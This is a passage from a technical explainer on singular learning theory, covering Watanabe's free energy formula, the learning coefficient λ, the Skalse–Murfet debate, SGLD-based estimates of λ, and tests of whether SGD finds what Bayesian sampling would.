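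Training the same model to output zero gives the loss a²b². Its solutions are the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0. λ is 1/2 everywhere on these axes, but m rises from 1 to 2 where they cross.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density φ(w) over the weights. After n examples, the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples, measured as the negative log of the probability the model gives to the data. The integral of this expression over all weights is the evidence, and its negative logarithm is the free energy Fₙ. Watanabe's theorem gives its size for large n:

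Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

The first term is the total loss on the n examples at the best weights, w₀. The second is a penalty that grows as the prior gives less probability to weights about that good. K(w) is how much higher the average loss over the whole source of data is at w than at w₀. Weights with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, and the region with K below 1/n has a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. For K = w² the calculation is exact, since the integral of exp(−nw²) is √(π/n), whose negative logarithm is ½ log n minus a constant.

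The third term is a smaller correction for multiplicity. Ordinary curvature affects only the bounded remainder, which also depends on the prior density near w₀ and the particular sample.

When λ = d/2, the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models that includes a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) interprets this penalty as a code length. With n examples, each weight needs to be recorded only to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes a code of length ½ log n, or about 10 bits for a million examples. A degenerate model can have a λ well below d/2, so it may need far fewer bits than ½ log n per weight.

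The formula also applies to the region around a single solution, and that region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F). Suppose two solutions have equal loss, but the first has λ = 10 and the second has λ = 11. With 10,000 examples, the first has about 10,000 times the posterior probability of the second, ignoring constants. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference internal model selection, a term it takes from Watanabe.

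The posterior can also favour a solution with a slightly higher loss when there are few examples. If that solution's loss is 0.01 higher per example and its λ is 10 lower, the posterior favours it until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at around 9,100 examples. After that, the posterior favours the solution with the lower loss.

"Equal loss" here means equal loss over the whole data distribution. In the modular addition example, the lookup table gets new sums wrong, so the first term of the formula rules it out as they arrive, whatever its λ.

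### Expected test error

The free energy is also the total loss of a learner who predicts each example from the ones before it. The expected loss on example n + 1 is therefore the expected value of Fₙ₊₁ minus that of Fₙ. The λ term contributes λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n, so

expected test loss ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n,

where L(w₀) is the lowest loss the model can reach on the whole source. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, the learner's expected loss is 0.005 above that minimum. An ordinary model with 1,000 non-redundant weights has λ = 500, so its excess would be 0.05.

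This is a proved link between the shape of a loss landscape and test performance, which the flatness measures lack. It holds for a learner that averages the predictions of all weights according to the posterior, and it doesn't establish whether SGD behaves similarly. A low λ also doesn't make L(w₀) low, so a model that cannot represent the truth may reach its best loss quickly and still predict badly.

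### Why smooth changes of coordinates leave λ alone

Near a solution, a smooth change of the weights' coordinates with a smooth inverse stretches volumes by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε), so it shrinks with the same exponent. Lau and colleagues give this proof and stress that it depends on ε going to zero. At any fixed ε, the volume can change.

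The result applies to every rescaling of a ReLU network's layers and to shifts such as u = w − 5, which changed several of the repaired sharpness measures. It also applies to the earlier example with minima at w = 1 and w = 8, where setting w = u³ changes the curvatures but leaves λ at 1/2 for both minima.

### A change of coordinates that moves λ

If the minimum is instead at w = 0, with loss w², substituting w = u³ again makes the loss u⁶. The model can still compute all the same functions, because every real number has exactly one real cube root. But the weights with loss below ε are now those with |u| < ε^(1/6), so the learning coefficient has dropped from 1/2 to 1/6. At ε = 0.000001, the low-loss weights fill 0.1% of the interval from −1 to 1 in w, and 10% of it in u.

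The proof above does not apply, because the inverse of u³ is the cube root, which is infinitely steep at zero. A wide range of u around zero maps to a tiny range of w, so choosing u at random gives a w near 0 much more often than choosing w at random.

In Watanabe's theory, λ belongs to the loss and the prior together. If the loss behaves like u^(2k) and the prior density like |u|^h near the minimum, then

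λ = (h + 1) / (2k).

A uniform prior on w becomes a density proportional to u² when written in terms of u. With h = 2 and k = 3, λ is still 1/2, because converting the prior along with the loss only renames the weights. The value 1/6 applies to a different learner, whose prior is uniform in u.

Jeffreys' prior would remove this dependence on coordinates. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, so it transforms correctly when the coordinates change. But Watanabe notes that it is zero at singularities, the degenerate points that give a model a λ below d/2, and that with this prior λ is at least d/2. Using it would therefore also remove the theory's preference for degenerate solutions.

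The learning coefficient λ measures how complex a solution is relative to a parametrization and a prior. Whether a low λ also means a simple function depends on how the model maps weights to functions.

### A network in which λ counts neurons

In some models the two agree. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, gives the example of a network with one hidden neuron that raises its input to the power r, so the output is baʳxʳ. If r is at least 2, λ is 1/(2r) when the correct output is always zero, which doesn't require the neuron, and 1/2 for any other function the network can compute. For r = 2, the zero function has λ = 1/4.

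Watanabe's rules extend this to larger networks, because when a loss is a sum of parts with separate weights, its λ is the sum of the parts' λs. In a network of two such neurons with r = 2, each with its own input, a function that needs both neurons has λ = 1, a function that needs one has λ = 3/4, and the zero function has λ = 1/2. The preference for low λ therefore favors functions that need fewer neurons in this example, and supporters of the theory hope the same is true in real networks.

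The functions that a polynomial network can compute form a geometric set, which may cross itself. Graziani's main result is a proof that λ has the same value at some of these crossings as at an ordinary point, so λ cannot always detect a crossing. The value of λ depends only on the weights near one solution, and the functions they compute may lie on just one of the branches that cross.

### Skalse's polynomial

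By 2023, some readers had taken the theory to explain why neural networks generalize. The reasoning was that Bayesian learning prefers solutions with low λ, that low λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalize. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objected to the middle step with a model that has 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

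The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the only training example, which is x = 1 with the answer 1. The constant function 1 is intuitively the best guess. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, λ, because more directions around it leave the function unchanged. For x⁴, the product of the last five weights must be zero, and if all five are zero, any four can move freely while the fifth stays at zero. For the constant function, that product must stay at 1, so moving any one of the five alone changes the output.

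The example doesn't quite do this under Watanabe's rules. If the data come from x⁴, with many different inputs, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so λ = 5/2, and λ is also 5/2 if the data come from the constant function. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the theory still favours x⁴, but only through the log log n term. If the data only ever repeat the one training example, λ is 1/2 at all five solutions, because θ₁ alone can correct any error.

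The argument holds if we make a small change and set the weights within each product equal. The coefficients then become θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵, and λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant, so the less plausible function is the "simpler" one.

Skalse's broader argument does not depend on this example. How a Bayesian learner generalizes depends on its prior and on its map from weights to functions. Skalse argues that singular learning theory abstracts away from both, so it cannot explain why neural networks in particular generalize well.

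Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the data source, the prior and the map, and that the polynomial model gets odd values because its map is odd. He is right about λ. But the theorems hold for both sensible and perverse maps, and they don't identify which maps give a low λ to the functions we would want, so that part of Skalse's conclusion stands.

### Murfet's reply

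Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of Lau's co-authors, did not work out which of Skalse's polynomials had the lower λ. He agreed that a model can give an implausible function a lower λ than a plausible one, but denied that this contradicts the theory. Kolmogorov complexity is an absolute measure, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, whereas the learning coefficient measures how many more bits it takes to halve the error of a nearly correct solution within a given model. Near w = 0, this is half a bit in the coordinate w and a sixth of a bit in u, although the target function is the same.

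Murfet also separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more weights than examples can generalize at all, and Murfet thinks the theory comes close to settling it. The second is why neural networks do generalize on natural data. Murfet conceded, "We don't understand what distinguishes neural networks from generic singular models", but still saw progress because the theory turns the second puzzle into the question of why networks have a low λ on such data.

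Skalse later added a note to the post saying that Murfet had clarified the point very well. They still disagreed, mostly about where to look for an answer. Skalse would study the map from weights to functions directly, and holds that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to give a function with a short program than one with a long program. Skalse thinks low λ probably does go with simple functions in neural networks, but that anyone who assumes both this and the map's bias toward short programs no longer needs λ to explain generalization.

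Lau and colleagues take up the criticism in their paper and offer a starker example with one weight between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the table has λ = 1/16. They agree that a bias towards low λ cannot by itself explain a bias towards simple functions. But they find the example contrived, because the weights of a real network seem more like source code than like a dial between two finished functions. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) studies a case where this is literally true, with weights that encode a Turing machine, and relates λ to the machine's internal structure. It treats λ as a starting point, since smaller terms in the free energy may matter a good deal when the task is to find a program.

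There is now a proved link between λ and program length. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, start from the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a string of data a probability by adding up 2^(−ℓ) for every program of length ℓ whose output begins with that string. They show that one fixed program can imitate a Bayesian learner for any number of examples, if the model is computable and never gives any outcome a probability too close to zero. Under the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, the negative logarithm of the Solomonoff probability of n examples is then at most

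nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

The remainder includes the length of the model's description, which does not grow with n. This explains Lau and colleagues' example, in which the lookup table has a low λ only because the model already contains the whole table. The result is an upper limit, so the data may have a much shorter description even when λ is high.

### Finite data and exact degeneracy

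Skalse also objected that the theory describes the limit of infinite data, where generalization was never mysterious. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) likewise calls the theory inherently asymptotic, and develops a version for finite datasets. Some of the theory's other conditions are hard to check. One is a bound on how much the loss differences vary between examples, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

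In one of Skalse's examples, the loss is x²y² and the solutions form a cross. Weights near the centre dominate the low-loss region as ε goes to zero, but this can happen slowly. Skalse contrasts this with the loss min(|x|, |y|), which has the same cross of solutions but also has kinks, as the loss of a ReLU network does. If both coordinates range from −1 to 1, the smaller square within 0.1 of the centre in each coordinate holds about 55% of the low-loss area for x²y² at ε = 10⁻⁸. For min(|x|, |y|), it holds only 10%, and this share does not grow as ε shrinks further.

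The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in high-dimensional networks the formula's error at finite n may be exponentially large in the number of weights. It adds that the formula requires the degeneracy to be exact. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has a small positive curvature at zero, so λ is 1/2. But when ε is well above a millionth, the w⁴ term dominates, and the volume of weights with loss below ε shrinks like ε^(1/4). A learner with 10,000 examples would therefore behave much as if λ were 1/4, and would need well over a million examples to behave as a λ of 1/2 predicts.

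## Estimating the learning coefficient, and what the estimates mean

Nobody can compute the learning coefficient, λ, exactly for a realistic network, so researchers estimate it. Most use a method that Lau and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, which moves the weights randomly around a solution and measures how much the loss rises on average.

### How the estimator works

The sampler starts at the trained weights w* and repeatedly adds

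(ε/2) · [γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L(w)] + noise

to the current weights w. Here n is the number of training examples, ∇L is the gradient on a random batch, and the noise is normal with variance ε for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights downhill, the noise pushes them around, and the term with γ acts like a spring attached to w*. The name of this procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

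If the steps are small and the run is long, the sampler should visit weights with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

This is a Bayesian posterior with a prior centred on w*, except that β changes how much the data count. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [average L(w) along the walk − L(w*)].

We can see why this gives λ by leaving out the spring and assuming that the volume of weights with excess loss below K grows like K^λ. The sampler favours low losses by a factor exp(−nβK), so the average excess loss is exactly λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. The average is 1/(2nβ) for both w² and 50w², because a steeper valley keeps the weight closer to the bottom. It is 1/(4nβ) for w⁴.

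Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator resembles the expected sharpness in PAC-Bayes bounds, which is also an average rise in loss under noise. PAC-Bayes noise usually has the same size in every direction, whereas the sampler moves further in directions where the loss is flat.

The inverse temperature β controls how high the sampler climbs in the loss landscape. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier, and if nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into another basin.

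The bias can shrink very slowly as nβ grows. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the loss u²v², for which λ is 1/2, as a test case. If both weights run from −1 to 1, even a perfect sampler would give about 0.41 at nβ = 10,000, and nβ would have to reach about 10⁴² for the estimate to come within 0.01 of the true value. To address this, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimates λ at several temperatures, fits a line to the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and extends the line to 1/log(nβ) = 0.

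### Coordinates come back in

λ does not change when someone rescales a network, but the spring and the step size both refer to distances between weights. A valley with curvature h should contribute 1/2 to the estimate. With the spring, it contributes

½ · h / (h + γ/(nβ)).

Directions with curvature far above γ/(nβ) therefore contribute fully to the estimate, and those far below it contribute little. In the two-weight model, let nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so γ/(nβ) = 10. The estimate is then about 0.08 at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), where it is 100, even though the function and λ are the same at both points. With γ = 1 and nβ = 10,000, both estimates would be very close to 0.5.

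The step size has a similar effect. Without a spring, a step size of ε multiplies the contribution of a valley with curvature h by 1/(1 − εnβh/4). With nβ = 100 and ε = 0.0002, this factor is 1.01 when h = 2 and 2 when h = 100. At twice that step size, the walk in the steeper valley no longer settles.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on small ReLU networks under the rescaling symmetry, varying the scaling factor over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same up to statistical error. But the ordinary sampler would have needed impractically small steps on the rescaled networks, so they set each layer's step size by hand, using the scaling factor they had applied. For a trained network where no such factor is known, the sampler would have to adjust its step sizes as it ran, which they did not test.

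They also have not proved that adding the spring leaves λ unchanged. They conjecture that it does under certain conditions on γ, and leave those conditions for later work.

### Networks with a known answer

The main test of accuracy uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. The two-weight model is the smallest example. Deep linear networks can only compute linear functions, but their loss landscapes are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for these networks' λ in 2024.

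Lau and colleagues ran the estimator on 545 random deep linear networks, in six sizes from about 1,000 weights to 100 million. A few runs diverged, but the other estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely at every size, including at solutions found by SGD.

These samplers probably stayed near the start because the runs were too short for them to go far, and the spring had little effect. For the largest networks, the step size was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and γ was 1. At those settings the spring needs about 100 million steps to pull a weight back, and the runs lasted 50,000 steps.

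Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found that the "true" values in this comparison were only lower bounds. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ of any exact solution, while the estimator measures λ around one particular solution, where it may be higher. They used newer mathematics to generate solutions whose λ they could calculate, both the most degenerate solutions and more typical ones. For typical solutions, the calculation is so slow that they had to stop at about 10,000 weights.

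A comparison of five samplers found that RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size for each weight, gave accurate results over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. Plain SGLD could also reach an average error near zero, but at those step sizes a significant share of its runs diverged.

The errors also depended on the solution. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers' estimates were consistently too high at typical solutions, though less variable. Since degenerate solutions have lower λ, both errors exaggerate how much simpler those solutions are than typical ones. This matters less for ranking solutions, and the adaptive samplers ordered more pairs of networks correctly than plain SGLD did.

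No theorem explains why these estimates work. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient does not grow too fast far from the solution. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails for two or more layers. In the two-weight model, the gradient grows like the cube of the weights, so a sampler that moves far enough from the solution overshoots by more at every step. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard identifying the region a sampler effectively covers as a central open problem.

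Deep linear networks also have only some of the kinds of degeneracy found in other models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) provides another source of exact values for testing estimates. It gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any two-weight model with a polynomial loss. The paper applies the algorithm to networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and finds that λ can fall as layers are added. Although it handles only two weights, the algorithm can expose estimation errors that a test on linear networks would miss.

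### Choosing the settings without the answer

For ordinary networks, researchers have to judge the sampler's settings by its behaviour. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out before it stops, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges.

They recommend checking the step size with a test from an older sampling method, which accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but they compute how often the older method would have accepted and aim for 90% to 95%. A lower rate calls for a smaller step, although their appendix mistakenly gives the opposite advice. They also plot the loss during the run and start averaging only once it has stopped rising.

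A negative estimate means the sampler found weights with a lower loss than the supposed minimum. Increasing γ, which sets how strongly the sampler is pulled back toward that minimum, can prevent this. But if γ is very large, the pull outweighs the loss, and the estimate no longer reflects the landscape. A suggested range for difficult cases is 1 to 10.

Another approach is to tune the sampler on a model whose λ is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) first looked for settings that reproduced the known λ of a deep linear network, then used them to narrow the search for its main experiment on the same network. This works less well for a language model, which may need quite different settings.

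*Compressibility Measures Complexity* gives the full settings for a study of the Pythia family of language models. For every model, nβ was 30 and γ was 300. Each estimate used four runs of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with at least a billion weights. The step size fell from 0.001 for the smallest model, with 14 million weights, to 0.000003 for the largest, with 6.9 billion. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single high-end GPU.

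Settings differ widely between studies. The last column of the table gives the curvature, calculated from the spring formula above, at which a direction counts for half its proper value.

| Study | Model | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Deep linear network, 100 million weights | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion weights | 30 | 300 | 10 |
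| *Patterning in Practice* (2026) | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 300 | 50,000 | 167 |

*Patterning in Practice* uses the sampler on the same kind of distribution, but to measure how a model responds to changes in its training data rather than to estimate λ. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used values of γ from 1 to 5 in small grokking experiments. Estimates from studies with such different settings are not on a common scale.

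The Pythia study, written by proponents of the theory, lists "several serious problems" with current practice. The estimates change with β, and they were not stable at the only value that theory supports. They were also implausibly small, in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. The table suggests a reason, since directions with a curvature well below 10 hardly counted. The study therefore compares only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings, on the assumption that the errors affect them all similarly.

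### Vaintrob's objection

Even a perfect sampler might not measure what the theory describes. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that real networks come close to meeting their conditions. The theorems require unlimited data and exact degeneracy. Almost any small imperfection in how a network represents its target removes the degeneracy, except where it comes from symmetries built into the architecture.

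For the earlier example w⁴ + 0.001w², where λ is 1/2, a perfect sampler without a spring would give 0.27 at nβ = 10,000 and 0.49 at nβ = 100 million. The 0.27 is a poor estimate of λ, but it correctly describes the landscape at the scale the sampler explored.

Vaintrob gives two cases in which the theory's prediction fails outright. The first is modular addition with a squared-error loss. Other researchers had analysed it with mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many similar parts, and had confirmed their predictions by experiment. In their account, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the network gets its sums approximately right because the errors of many neurons average out. The main term of the free energy is then the sum of similar contributions from all the neurons, not a contribution from the region around any one degenerate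 point. This term need not be a rational number, whereas λ always is.

The other case is low-rank factorization, which approximates a large weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones. The theory gives a useful prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. But in trained networks, most of them shrink gradually, with the i-th proportional to about i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). At an exponent of −0.4, the 1,000th is 0.063 times the first and the 2,000th is 0.048 times the first, so there is no natural place to start treating them as zero. Vaintrob reports that wherever one puts the cut-off, the theory predicts the wrong form for the free energy, even in general terms.

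The post omits much of the mathematics for this case, so readers can't fully check it. Vaintrob concedes that factorizing a fixed matrix may be a poor model of how a whole network learns.

Supporters of the theory answer that physicists routinely use such expansions far from the limit in which they are exact, and that only experiments can show where they work. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the theory just because datasets are finite, but it does not address a worked example in which the prediction fails. The two sides are closer on what the estimates mean. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature acts as a "resolution dial", so the sampler responds to a simplified version of the landscape.

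Vaintrob does not want researchers to stop making these estimates. In physics, a system's heat capacity is the rate at which its average energy rises with temperature. If the loss is treated as the energy and 1/(nβ) as the temperature, λ̂ is a heat capacity, and it is well defined even if the landscape has no exact singularity. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that in networks trained on modular addition, λ̂ tracks the description length of what the network has learned, whether the network memorizes or generalizes. The dispute is over whether results like this support singular learning theory in particular, or only the more general link between information and thermodynamics.

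### Compressibility as an independent check

If λ̂ measures complexity, networks with a higher λ̂ should be harder to compress. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tests this with quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. The researchers used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5.

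Within each model, the required number of values rose almost linearly with λ̂ over a large part of training (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), though the fits left out some checkpoints. Changing the permitted rise in loss had little effect on the shape of the curves.

Other ways of damaging the weights gave weaker results:

| Change to the weights | Relation to λ̂ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimize the loss | Close to a straight line for much of training |
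| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, worse fit |
| Splitting matrices into thinner factors | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the largest model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| Noise of the same size on every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads at random | Too erratic to compare |

The straight lines are weaker evidence of a link between λ̂ and the required number of values than they look, because each line follows a single model through training, and both quantities mostly rise as training goes on. Two quantities that rise steadily together will correlate strongly even if they have little to do with each other. Plotting the number of values against the training step instead of λ̂ gave similar curves. A stricter test would compare networks at the same stage of training that differ in λ̂ for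 some other reason.

The check is also only partly independent, because rounding the weights and letting them wander both measure how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

The theory also predicts far fewer bits than the experiment used. An informal argument in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* puts the bits needed per weight at about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted rise in loss. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, that is less than a ten-millionth of a bit, while the coarsest rounding the scheme allows takes 2 bits per weight. Some gap is expected because simple rounding is far from the best possible compression, but one this large means the experiment supports using λ̂ to rank checkpoints, not to count bits.

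### Measuring the volume directly

Volume can also be estimated without estimating λ. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) define a region of weights whose predictions are close to those of a trained network, for example within a KL divergence of 0.01. They measure the region's volume under the distribution used to initialize training, which gives the probability that a randomly initialized network would already behave almost exactly like the trained one.

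This has a clear meaning at a finite tolerance, so Vaintrob's objection does not apply to it. But it depends on how the function is written. In the two-weight model with standard normal starting weights, the probability density at (10, 0.1) is about 5 × 10⁻²² times the density at (1, 1), because a starting weight as large as 10 is extremely rare.

We could also estimate λ from the volumes at two tolerances, without a spring or a temperature. For the loss w², cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10, which gives λ = 1/2.

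In a large network, however, the volume is hard to measure. A random sample of directions from the solution will probably miss the ones that make up most of the volume. In d dimensions, a direction's contribution grows with the d-th power of the distance one can move along it before the predictions change too much. With only 1,000 weights, a direction that reaches 10% further than the others counts about 10⁴¹ times as much as each of them.

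## Whether gradient training picks what Bayesian learning would pick

A low learning coefficient, λ, makes a solution likely under a Bayesian posterior, but people train networks with gradient descent, not by sampling weights from that posterior. λ can predict which solution training reaches only if the two procedures tend to reach the same solutions. *Patterning* calls this agreement a hypothesis, not a theorem. Some researchers have tested the hypothesis by comparing trained networks with random ones that fit the same data, and others by checking whether λ explains what small networks learn.

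### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how often SGD and Bayesian sampling find the same function. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 1.85 million weights, and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it classified them all correctly, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. They repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. Each possible list of 100 labels counted as one function, which gives about 10³⁰ functions that fit the training data.

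For the Bayesian side, the researchers used the fact that the outputs of a random network approach a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process, as its layers get wider. Sampling from the posterior of a Gaussian process is easy, whereas guessing weights was hopeless because random weights almost never fit 10,000 images.

SGD and the Gaussian process repeatedly found the same functions. A few tens of these made up 90% of the results under each method, and a given function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier reported similar agreement for functions of binary inputs, along with some signs that SGD can diverge from random sampling.

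The agreement is less striking than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different test images are nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of the individual images gives a good estimate of a function's probability. With fewer than two mistakes per hundred images, two methods will agree on the likely functions if they agree on which few digits are hard to read. The similar error rates are still good evidence that a Bayesian learner can generalize about as well as SGD without following gradients. But the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, which has no finite set of weights for measuring λ.

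### Guess and check

Sampling finite networks is possible if the training set is tiny. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. This supports the volume hypothesis that networks generalize because good solutions fill more of the low-loss region than bad ones do. But the method soon becomes too slow as the training set grows. Random labels for 32 two-class images are all correct about once in 4.3 billion tries.

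In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the match between SGD and guess and check to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish once the network classifies every training example correctly, and SGD effectively stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small image classifiers on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check stayed about the same.

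Changing the scale of the weights couldn't improve guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive number changes no predicted label. The distribution of random classifiers is therefore the same at every scale, and so is a posterior over the classifiers that fit the data. Such a posterior can't explain why SGD's accuracy depends on the scale.

Another test started SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but SGD still raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. It moved them from the typical part of the zero-error region to a small part where networks generalize better.

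Widening the networks improved results for SGD but mostly made no difference for guess and check. For handwritten digits, the convolutional networks in this comparison had between 269 and 43,746 weights. Adding depth made guess and check worse, and either made SGD worse or left it unchanged. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a similar result about width for matrix factorization, where guess and check falls to chance level as the model gets wider. But it also proves that guess and check improves with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw on their small training sets.

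Guess and check differs from the posterior in Watanabe's theory. It accepts every network that gets all the training labels right, however narrowly, whereas a posterior based on cross-entropy gives more weight to networks that assign those labels higher probability. SGD also lowers cross-entropy, and it keeps pushing the training examples away from the decision boundary after they are all classified correctly. Part of SGD's advantage over guess and check may therefore come from using a different loss.

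### The gap shrinks with more data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out that the negative results come from training sets of a few dozen images. They describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2026) that used larger training sets and a sampling method from molecular dynamics. In many of its models, the most common solutions with low training loss did at least as well on new data as those found by carefully tuned SGD, although in one case this no longer held once the network was wide enough.

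To test the range in between, they used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. Guessing would never fit 600 such images. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many of the possible networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It takes a random walk that flips a few weights at a time, and accepts a move from one combination to another with probability

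min(1, g(old) / g(new)),

where g is the current estimate of how many networks have that combination. Each visit raises the estimate for the combination visited, which makes the walk less likely to return there. After enough steps, the walk visits rare combinations as often as common ones, and g stops changing much. The researchers can then read off the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly.

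SGD's advantage over this typical network generally shrank as the training set grew, across three designs and two datasets. Mingard and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With 301 training examples from a radar dataset, the Adam optimizer had a lower error than the Gaussian process (4.59% against 5.41%), but with 10,000 digits the Gaussian process had a slightly lower error than SGD.

So with enough data, random sampling may generalize about as well as training does, but this doesn't show that the two choose the same function when several fit the data. Two methods with 97% test accuracy can still disagree on inputs unlike the test set. These tests also don't involve λ, which is defined by the volume of the low-loss region around a solution, and weights that can only be +1 or −1 have no such region.

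### From simple solutions to accurate ones

Studies that do measure λ mostly use networks whose competing solutions researchers already understand. Zhongtian Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. These autoencoders store more features than they have hidden dimensions, and they can arrange those features in several ways. The theory predicts which arrangement the posterior favours as the number of examples grows. SGD moved between the same arrangements, from high loss and low λ to low loss and high λ. Because the theory's prediction was about a Bayesian learner receiving more data, the match with SGD over training time was an observation rather than a predicted result.

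Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for the same trade-off in transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contains 16 input–output pairs generated by one linear rule plus noise. The rule has eight coefficients and comes from a fixed list of M rules. The network has to predict each output from the pairs before it. It can memorize the list and work out which rule fits the pairs so far, or it can use ridge regression, a standard way to estimate the coefficients of any linear rule. Memorizing gives a slightly lower training loss but fails on new rules.

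With 16 to 128 training rules, the networks first approached ridge regression, and their loss on new rules fell. They then switched to the memorized list, and that loss rose again. With 362 or more training rules, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

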